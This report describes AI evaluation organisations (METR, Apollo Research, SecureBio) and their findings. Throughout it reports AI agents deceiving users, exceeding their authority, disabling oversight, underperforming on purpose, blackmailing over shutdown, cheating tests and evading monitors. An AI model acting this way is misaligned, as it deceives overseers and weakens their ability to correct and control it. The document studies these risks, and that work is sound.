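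METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected its choices. It had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

### Means, motive and opportunity

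METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things agents are able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). An agent needs all three, so strong evidence that any one is missing is enough to be reassuring.

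To assess whether agents had the means for a hidden operation, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and they completed some tasks that would take people weeks. Agents did best where they could easily check their progress, such as when searching for software vulnerabilities. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a hidden operation would need most.

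To assess motive, METR collected incidents from company publications, private company reports and its own tests. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some of these actions were egregious, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to experiments designed to make a model misbehave.

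Wanting to finish a task counts as a motive because an agent does not have to want power to start a rogue deployment. An agent that runs out of computing power halfway through a difficult task might start unauthorised copies of itself on other machines to finish it, and hide them because it expects someone to object. That would be a rogue deployment, although an agent with no aim beyond the task would have little reason to keep it going afterwards.

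Some accounts of METR's findings have been less precise than its reports. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on reducing global risks, wrote that models at all four companies could start minimal rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals". METR wrote that they "plausibly" could, and most of its evidence concerned agents pursuing goals that people had given them.

On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so companies could probably catch a plot by reading that reasoning. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and a capable adversary could disable or fool some of it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's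 notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors as the researcher did, because they have to do much of their planning in text that monitors can read.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026. The agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust, and they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Because capabilities were advancing rapidly, METR predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

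### Why METR assesses companies, and what it leaves out

An agent with broad permissions and weak monitoring is more dangerous than the same agent under close supervision, and a test of the model alone would miss the difference. METR can also repeat a company assessment on a schedule, whether or not the company is about to release anything. METR said its broad access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

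By the autumn METR was listing a second exercise, covering August to October 2026. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers help METR publicly answer three questions. The first is whether a company's internal incidents or training methods point to worse misalignment than anyone has seen. A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The second is whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third is how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company.

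Although METR studied each company separately, it tried not to invite public comparisons between them. This probably made four competitors more willing to take part. But a regulator or customer cannot learn from the public report which company had the weakest monitoring, and a company with weak monitoring faces little public pressure to improve it.

METR limited the study to agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company. It did not study what terrorists or hostile states might do with a model, so its conclusion is not evidence about biological weapons. METR also did not claim that existing agents could take over the world. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* acknowledges this, even though its publisher, Secure AI Now, campaigns for tighter control of AI. The restriction to harm within an AI company is hard to maintain in practice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging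 Face in July 2026, they were running in OpenAI's own tests, but the victim was another company.

### The first review of Anthropic's reasoning

METR has also examined risk arguments written by others. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They used "sabotage" to mean misaligned actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the data used to train its successors. They also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

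METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) agreed with the conclusion. METR's main objection was that a model might be able to deceive without reasoning in writing. During training, it could pick up a habit of concealing unwanted aims or recognising tests, and act on it without any visible plan. In that case, Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 could not hide complicated reasoning would be irrelevant. METR still thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

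Anthropic changed its argument considerably during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The most useful change came from the assurance checklist. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

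This shows that an outside reviewer can add something useful without running experiments, and that a company can give a wrong answer in good faith to a question on which the whole argument depends. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed only one such interview by the time it published. It took many of the company's other statements on trust, and admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

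### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. It had promised such reports because it expected its upcoming models to be close to its threshold for automating AI research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agreed with that rating but found the case for it weaker in several places.

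METR's biggest disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misalignment. Many of them used artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as such. METR thought the good results were not very informative without a study of how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. It also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests, and METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain".

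METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Most of it came from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had at first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. These five changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them.

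Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from the updated review. METR (2026) still recommends reading its review of the original report, because it shows what Anthropic argued before anyone outside the company challenged it. Anthropic and METR settled other points in private correspondence. In one exchange, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

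The survey mattered even more in METR's next review, which covered the section on AI systems automating research and development in Anthropic's first full risk report. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from such automation was very low, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on its own reasoning.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer employees could give to the survey's most important question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees believed the chance was 1% or 40%, and a 40% chance is not very low. The survey's title and wording might also have nudged people towards saying the model was less capable, and METR knew from its own experiments how badly people judge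 AI's effect on their work.

METR also had a deeper objection, which was that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still did part of the work. Anthropic had concluded that the danger was low for now because, it argued, Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But if AI systems wrote all the code and ran all the experiments, for example, progress might be many times faster even with humans still choosing the direction. METR's study of Anthropic that November strengthened this objection by estimating that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

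METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections in response. Anthropic was to admit that one participant it had counted as answering negatively had never directly answered the key question, and to make clear that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. These corrections made the report more accurate but did not supply the missing evidence, and in its updated review METR still found the argument inadequate.

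Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both the March and the May reviews but did not use it. The only redaction was one minor point that METR reworded in March. The May review is fairly good evidence that METR will criticise a company that could stop it from publishing. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found a serious danger, because a company that wanted to look trustworthy would have been unwise to block the May review.

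### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Mowshowitz summarised the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. This was much the same verdict as in May, except that METR was now agreeing with a higher rating.

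In 2025 METR proposed that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and it found the company's suggested steps promising. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists among the August report's topics "exposing the chain of thought reasoning to grading pressure quite a lot" and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these problems, but METR's advice was evidently not enough to prevent them.

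### Where the conclusions could fail

METR's conclusions depend heavily on models' written reasoning being a fairly accurate record of their thinking. METR reads it to check that a model is not underperforming on purpose, to look for hidden aims, and to judge whether monitors would catch a plot. If training has taught a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, METR could be wrong about means, motive and opportunity at once.

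METR checked this itself for the Frontier Risk Report, rather than relying only on the companies' word. It tested models on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and it used information about how the models are built to establish that the companies' best systems could not carry out long chains of reasoning silently. This is good evidence against a long secret plan, but weaker evidence against the habitual deception that METR had worried about in Opus 4, because such deception may need hardly any reasoning. In its March review, METR mentioned preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 and other recent models sometimes evaded monitoring competently with their reasoning turned off.

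METR judged that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust enough to withstand an active investigation or a determined shutdown. But a company starts those only after it notices something, so a small rogue deployment might last a long time because nobody knew to look for it.

METR agreed with Anthropic in March and May partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident or any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about a released model, since a great many users would have had the chance to notice problems. But a company does not have this evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model, or when only its own staff use the model. By May Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's review covered.

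Some critics think METR makes AI look more capable than it is. Witkin points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, one of the task sets behind the time horizon, have public solutions that models have probably seen in training. He does not know how many of those tasks METR used in the final measurement. If he is right, METR's conclusion about GPT-5 is stronger, because the model was even further from the threshold than METR thought. The claim that agents could start rogue deployments would be weaker, but METR also based it on real incidents and on the companies' own use of agents. Sceptics have a better case against the evidence on motive, because cheating on a task is very different from running a secret operation.

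Other critics worry that METR sees only what companies choose to show it. Secure AI Now objects that no federal rule requires a company to accept an independent assessment of its internal risks. METR admits leaving out claims that were unflattering to the companies and does not mention leaving out any flattering ones, so these omissions would mostly make the companies look better. METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments, by itself or others, should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

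## Apollo Research: scheming, policy advice and a commercial product

Apollo Research, a British evaluator that began work in 2023, mainly studies hidden aims in AI systems. METR also looks for hidden aims, as one part of judging whether a company could lose control of its AI agents. Since 2026 Apollo has also offered companies a product that monitors AI agents for deception and other failures.

### From auditing deception to securing AI

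Apollo Research says that "some of the most dangerous risks" come from scheming frontier AI, partly because deception can hide other dangers. *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) argues that a model that can deceive its testers could conceal its skill at hacking, which would make the hacking test worthless. This is a good reason to study scheming even if it is rare, but it does not show that models will acquire hidden aims, which is what sceptics doubt.

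When it launched in 2023, Apollo called deception "a crucial component of many catastrophic risk scenarios". It hoped that detecting deception reliably would let researchers check their safety methods and show lawmakers concrete failures. Its primary goal that year was to create tools and research that reduce catastrophic risks, and it planned to audit the most advanced models. Apollo described itself as a start-up to American officials in early 2024 and as a non-profit in its policy positions that June. By November 2026 it described its mission as "securing frontier AI systems" across development, deployment and governance. Deception has remained central to its work, but "securing" fits a company that sells security software better than the auditor Apollo planned to be in 2023.

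### Who owns and pays Apollo

Apollo started as a project of Rethink Priorities, a charity that received donations on its behalf, and in April 2025 it still relied primarily on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one grant of $2,178,700. Donations of that size were hard to find, and in December 2024 Apollo's leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising while the organisation looked for donors who would commit to recurring seven-figure sums (Apollo Research, 2024).

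In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company committed to a stated public purpose. It argued that demand for its work was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and others. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. Donors still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

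To protect its mission, Apollo reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress, holds the first of these seats on what is currently a three-person board. The second will be created only when the board grows to six. For now, the other two directors could outvote Kokotajlo unless he has a veto, and the announcement doesn't mention one.

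Apollo also charges for evaluations, which METR does not. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market value, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in an organisation do not work on its evaluation. Apollo defends its fees on the grounds that established industries pay their evaluators, and its trouble with donors makes this argument somewhat more convincing.

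Fees matter more when one client dominates. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 model assessments, of which 12 were of OpenAI models, three of Anthropic's and one of Meta's. These counts don't show how much of Apollo's income comes from each company, but OpenAI's share could easily exceed the 10% or 15% limit that other professions set for a single client. Apollo's homepage also carries praise from OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Apollo would look more independent without endorsements from people whose models it tests.

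### Policy advice and what came of it

Apollo has advised governments since its first months. In October 2023 it advised the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce on the Taskforce's possible future role as a safety regulator, and encouraged it to focus on national security and systemic risk. The Taskforce became what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers. The institute's focus on security matches Apollo's advice, but the government would probably have cared about security anyway. The institute valued Apollo's expertise enough to contract it to develop deception evaluations.

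In early 2024 Apollo Research sent detailed evidence to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for comments on its duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. Apollo wanted people independent of the developer to do some of the testing for dangerous capabilities, using methods hidden from the developer. Otherwise a company might train its model to pass the test without fixing the underlying danger. Apollo cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators criticised the way much of the safety assurance had in effect passed to Boeing.

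Apollo also asked NIST to develop standards for evaluators themselves, and proposed that a government agency collect data on harms and near misses from AI systems. If a model caused harm after passing its evaluation, the agency could ask whether the evaluation or the evaluator was at fault. American regulators track the side effects of approved medicines in much the same way. The proposal goes against Apollo's narrow interest, since such data would expose an evaluator that kept missing dangers.

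In 2024, Apollo told governments that evaluations alone cannot assure safety, and that developers should test models throughout their life, including before using them internally. To build up the third-party sector, it recommended a code of conduct, shared methods, a network of selected evaluators and eventually certification. Certification could improve quality, but it would also favour the few organisations established enough to qualify, including Apollo. Apollo later urged American defence and intelligence agencies to add scheming evaluations to their testing of AI systems, which would create more demand for the kind of work it sells. Apollo's interest in these two recommendations does not make them wrong, but officials should also seek other opinions on them.

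Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists meetings with the European AI Office, the American and British institutes, US intelligence officers, congressional staff and members of the House of Lords. Apollo says its work on dangerous-capability evaluations has informed legislation on both sides of the Atlantic, but it names no law. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind Apollo's evidence to NIST. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, resembles the shared methods Apollo had called for, but other groups wanted them too. On this record, Apollo has had plenty of access to officials, but no government measure can be traced to its advice.

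Apollo's clearest success is with a company, OpenAI. In September 2026 Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators therefore needed the same access as employees. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading. On 1 October Apollo published four claims about scheming that a developer's safety argument should establish. On 16 November it announced a four-month pilot in which six of its evaluators would work inside OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the pilot also examines four claims.

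Apollo probably shaped what its own pilot examines. It deserves less credit for the idea of embedding evaluators, because by 12 September, before Apollo published these proposals, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit them. OpenAI also granted less access than Apollo had asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

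### How Apollo tests for scheming

Apollo's best-known experiments put a model in an invented situation where deception would help it. In a 2023 study, a model managed a stock portfolio for a struggling company and received an illegal insider tip. After trading on the tip, it sometimes hid its reason for the trade from its manager. In a December 2024 study of six models, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve this at all costs. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to protect their assigned goal. In another test, a model did worse on maths questions after learning that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of them correctly.

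In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a larger study, in which they tried to remove the behaviour as well as find it. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, with limited access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers did not think existing models could carry out full-blown schemes, so they measured "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Examples include lying, secretly breaking a rule and underperforming on purpose. They found covert actions in o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

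They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read written principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle banned covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to report violations, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it could not do it honestly. The researchers tested whether the models had learned more than how to pass their training exercises, using 26 evaluations with over 180 environments that different people had built by different methods.

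The training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about thirtyfold in each. On a separate OpenAI test, made of conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, it reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%, leaving almost half of it in place. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

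One possible explanation is that the models knew they were being tested. *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, by Tangermann, quotes a passage of o3's reasoning in which the model worked through the rules of an exercise and concluded, "So it's a trap." Such remarks became more common after the anti-scheming training and after ordinary training to improve the models' abilities. To find out whether the models' suspicion affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they believed they were being tested, though the experiment does not establish how much.

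The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that after the training, some models cited the anti-scheming rules correctly and still acted covertly, while others misquoted the rules to justify what they did. The researchers also gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor, then applied the safety training. The sabotage stopped, but hostile prompts could bring it back. When they further trained a safety-trained model purely for performance, its deceptive actions increased again. This last result is worrying because developers keep training their models for performance.

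Contrary to Tangermann's headline, the study did not find that OpenAI was teaching its models to deceive people while covering their tracks. OpenAI had named this outcome as a major way that training models not to scheme could fail. The researchers could not fully rule it out, because a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

OpenAI wrote that deployed models had little opportunity to scheme in ways that could do significant harm, and that it had no evidence that they could suddenly start scheming in such ways. Most failures were simple, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. OpenAI expected the danger to grow as people gave AI systems longer and more consequential tasks, and it judged the field unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read.

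This reassurance covered deployed models, but events in 2026 showed that serious problems can start before deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. UA.News also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo's assessment of that model in July 2026 had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Both findings can be correct, because a model can leave such notes and still be no more dangerous than its predecessors. But the notes strengthen Apollo's case for examining training itself.

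### Are scheming evaluations good science?

Two months before the study appeared, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the methods of scheming research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Enthusiastic researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimp who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

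Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in many scheming studies: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously. They did not deny that AI systems might scheme or that the danger could be extreme, and they acknowledged that some of the research was already good.

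David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the paper showed that the evaluations rested on a flawed methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. He also pointed to an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional user who planned to shut them down. Sacks was right that researchers can easily produce such a result if they want it, but he used the paper to dismiss existing research, while Summerfield and colleagues had asked for more rigorous research.

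Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, openly said he had wanted a shocking demonstration. His team had removed the model's harmless ways of avoiding shutdown one by one, though the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had made clear that this was a stress test, and did not think researchers were necessarily to blame when others misread it. Others objected that the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that his work was being lumped in, although the institute's researchers had praised its strong control condition.

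Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, agreed that the criticisms applied only to some papers, but wished that machine-learning researchers had more training in experimental design. Two researchers outside the companies wanted a higher standard of proof. Harry Mayne of Oxford argued that researchers should call a model scheming only if it acts of its own accord. José Orallo of Cambridge thought they should establish how likely bad behaviour is, when it becomes more likely, and what causes it, rather than just find one prompt that produces it.

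Apollo's December 2024 study is open to several of these objections. Its researchers told models that nothing mattered except the goal, so a model that disabled its oversight may just have been following an emphatic instruction. Apollo nonetheless wrote in the abstract that models "readily engage" in scheming. On its research page, it wrote more carefully that they can do so "when strongly nudged". Apollo also took excerpts from the models' written reasoning as evidence that they understood they were scheming, although researchers dispute how faithfully such text reflects what a model is doing.

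The complaint about missing controls is less fair to Apollo. In the maths test, the researchers compared results with and without the threat to deployment. For the 2023 trading study, Apollo told NIST that it had varied the pressure on the model and the safeguards, and had checked whether giving the model space to write down its reasoning had encouraged it to play a deceptive character. It reran one variation after outside researchers commented. Apollo had also told NIST that this kind of testing shows that a capability exists, not how often it would appear in ordinary use. Much of the public argument would have been unnecessary if that caveat had accompanied the results.

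The 2025 study addresses more of the criticism. It reports rates across many environments, compares the same models before and after training, and tests one cause of the behaviour by editing the models' reasoning, which partly does what Orallo wanted. It still relies on invented situations and on trusting the models' reasoning. Its 13% rate of covert action comes from tests designed to provoke such action, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's claim of early signs "across all frontier models today" is also broader than the evidence, which covers only a selection of models.

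Apollo has also published findings that complicate its own account of scheming, which suggests that its aim is not only to raise alarm. It reported that its simpler tests for the ingredients of scheming had limited power to predict results on its full scheming tests. In a July 2026 paper, it found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on production models increases "reward-seeking", in which a model does whatever it thinks its grader will reward. Reward-seeking could explain some apparent scheming without any hidden long-term aim.

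Evaluators now also have to worry about the opposite error of missing real scheming. In 2026 Redwood Research argued that existing tests do not strongly support the confidence that companies and evaluators, including METR, place in their ability to detect dangerous models. Apollo seems to share much of this worry. In February it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Apollo Research (2026) argued that more capable models will probably get better at hiding this awareness, and that evaluators therefore need to examine a model's internal workings as well as what it writes.

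### Selling Watcher

In February 2026 Apollo introduced Watcher, software that monitors AI agents while they work. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) warned potential customers that coding agents were "strategically lying to their users", writing insecure code and deleting data. Apollo Research's *Introducing Watcher for AI Oversight* said Watcher could detect more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception. Watcher now has a free version that anyone can install, described in Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, and a paid version for large organisations. By November Apollo claimed that Watcher was processing trillions of tokens a month.

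Apollo has a clear conflict of interest, because it tells governments and the public that AI agents may deceive people and earns money from companies that want protection against such deception. Its advertising also uses terms from its research. A coding agent that falsely reports finishing a job is lying, but in its joint work with Apollo, OpenAI had described this as a simple form of deception. The word "strategically" in the advertising makes such a lie sound closer to scheming than the launch text justifies.

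Two things make the conflict less serious than it looks. Watcher would be useful even if no model ever schemed, because agents also leak passwords and delete files by mistake. Apollo's published assessments also do not read like sales material. It judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, and found no substantially elevated risk in GPT-5.5. Fees from AI companies give Apollo a reason to be reassuring, but it would be rash to assume that this cancels out the incentive to be alarming that comes from selling Watcher.

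Apollo also has a narrower conflict of interest that is harder to excuse. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* describes pilots in 2026 in which Apollo attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. Those systems do much the same job as Apollo's Watcher, which works with both companies' coding agents. Apollo was therefore testing competing products, and could use what it learned to improve or advertise its own. Its pilot inside OpenAI raises the same problem, because Apollo's access includes OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo says it is helping OpenAI fix the vulnerabilities it found, which benefits users whatever Apollo's motives.

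Apollo also publishes its own results for its product, Watcher. *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Those numbers may well be right, but Apollo would not accept an AI company's test of its own model as sufficient, and buyers have the same reason to want an outside test.

Apollo's safeguards only partly address the conflict between selling Watcher and testing monitors that compete with it. The product team sits in a separate arm of the company, and the mission director can object if sales start to distort the research. But the published conflict-of-interest policy dates from November 2025, before Watcher launched, and does not mention products. It removes employees with a financial interest in OpenAI from evaluations of OpenAI, but has no equivalent rule for employees who would gain if Watcher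 outsold OpenAI's monitor. Apollo also argues that making AI agents safe will take far more money and engineering than donors can provide, and that a commercial product can pay for it. That is a reasonable case for selling Watcher, but not a reason for Apollo to test competing monitors.

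## SecureBio: evaluating biological risk

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studies how people might misuse AI systems, whereas METR and Apollo mainly study what the systems might do of their own accord. Tests for hidden aims would not detect the risk of misuse, because a model that faithfully follows every instruction could still help someone make a dangerous virus.

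### From pandemics to AI models

SecureBio worked on biological risk before it began studying AI. In its evidence to NIST on President Biden's executive order, it said it specialised in technical research to reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics driven by advances in synthetic biology and bioengineering. By then it had expanded its technical team to study the misuse of AI, after a year of rapid progress in AI. SecureBio has ties to Sculpting Evolution, an MIT research group, and another of its teams, the NAO, runs a system that looks for threatening genetic sequences. SecureBio would therefore have useful work to do even if AI added little to the danger, which gives it somewhat less reason to exaggerate AI's risks than an organisation that only evaluates AI, though this is less true of its AI team, which tripled in size in 2025.

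In *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, SecureBio says it wants to measure how much easier models make it to recreate known dangerous agents, and whether they offer scientific insights that could help someone develop new ones. It hopes the results will inform companies' safety frameworks.

SecureBio asked NIST to cover biosecurity in its guidance on AI risk, and it joined NIST's AI safety consortium. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), also report a research contract with CAISI, a part in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the European AI Office, and briefings for national-security officials and export-control policymakers. Governments that pay for tests presumably want the results, so these contracts are better evidence of influence than a list of meetings. They still don't show that any government changed a decision because of SecureBio's findings.

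### Payment from companies and work on their safeguards

SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It also has several grants from what its directors call the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum. It licenses its evaluations to several AI companies and does other work for them, including assessing models before release. SecureBio asks the companies to cover its costs for some of this work and accepts no payment for some. It discloses which arrangement applied in each public report, and it never accepts payment that depends on the result. This puts SecureBio between METR, which refuses company money, and Apollo, which charges a market price.

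Licensing lets a company run the test on every version of a model rather than wait for an outsider to get access. The drawback, which Apollo raised with NIST, is that a company that knows the test can train its model to pass it.

SecureBio also helps to build safeguards. It has given companies training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter the material several frontier models learned from. If the filtering works, it may reduce the danger more directly than any evaluation, since a model is less able to explain what it never learned. But when SecureBio later assesses one of those models, it is partly assessing its own work, a conflict that its rules on payment do not cover.

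### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025. It has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. People usually learn these skills from experience or from a colleague. The test measures knowledge that could be misused, but it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

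Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's multiple-response test, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The score is low partly because test-takers must select every correct option, so someone who knows most of the answer can still get the question wrong. Leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in 2025, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

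Scores for newer models need careful interpretation because developers do not all test their models on the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers only the 107 questions that do not need images, and warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test. Comparisons with human experts on SecureBio's tests also probably favour the experts unfairly, because each expert answered a selection of questions in their own field, while a model answers all of them. Once models are well ahead of experts, a gain of a few points on the VCT is weak evidence of whether the danger has grown.

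SecureBio has therefore written harder tests and kept several of them private. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. In other tests, AI agents work on a long task with tools. According to Mueller and Donoughe, agents can increasingly carry out biosecurity-relevant work, but they apply their knowledge inconsistently in design tasks with many steps.

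Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in their model documentation or risk frameworks, and the VCT came up throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology. Epoch AI found in mid-2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT was among the three most common sets. SecureBio's directors call the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question". If such tests are a poor guide to danger, several companies' safety decisions share the same weakness.

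### From a test score to a pandemic

For a high score to mean a higher chance of catastrophe, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The model can answer hard written questions about practical virology.
2. It gives equally good help with a dangerous virus, in spite of its safeguards.
3. The user knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.
4. The user obtains materials and equipment and succeeds at the physical work.
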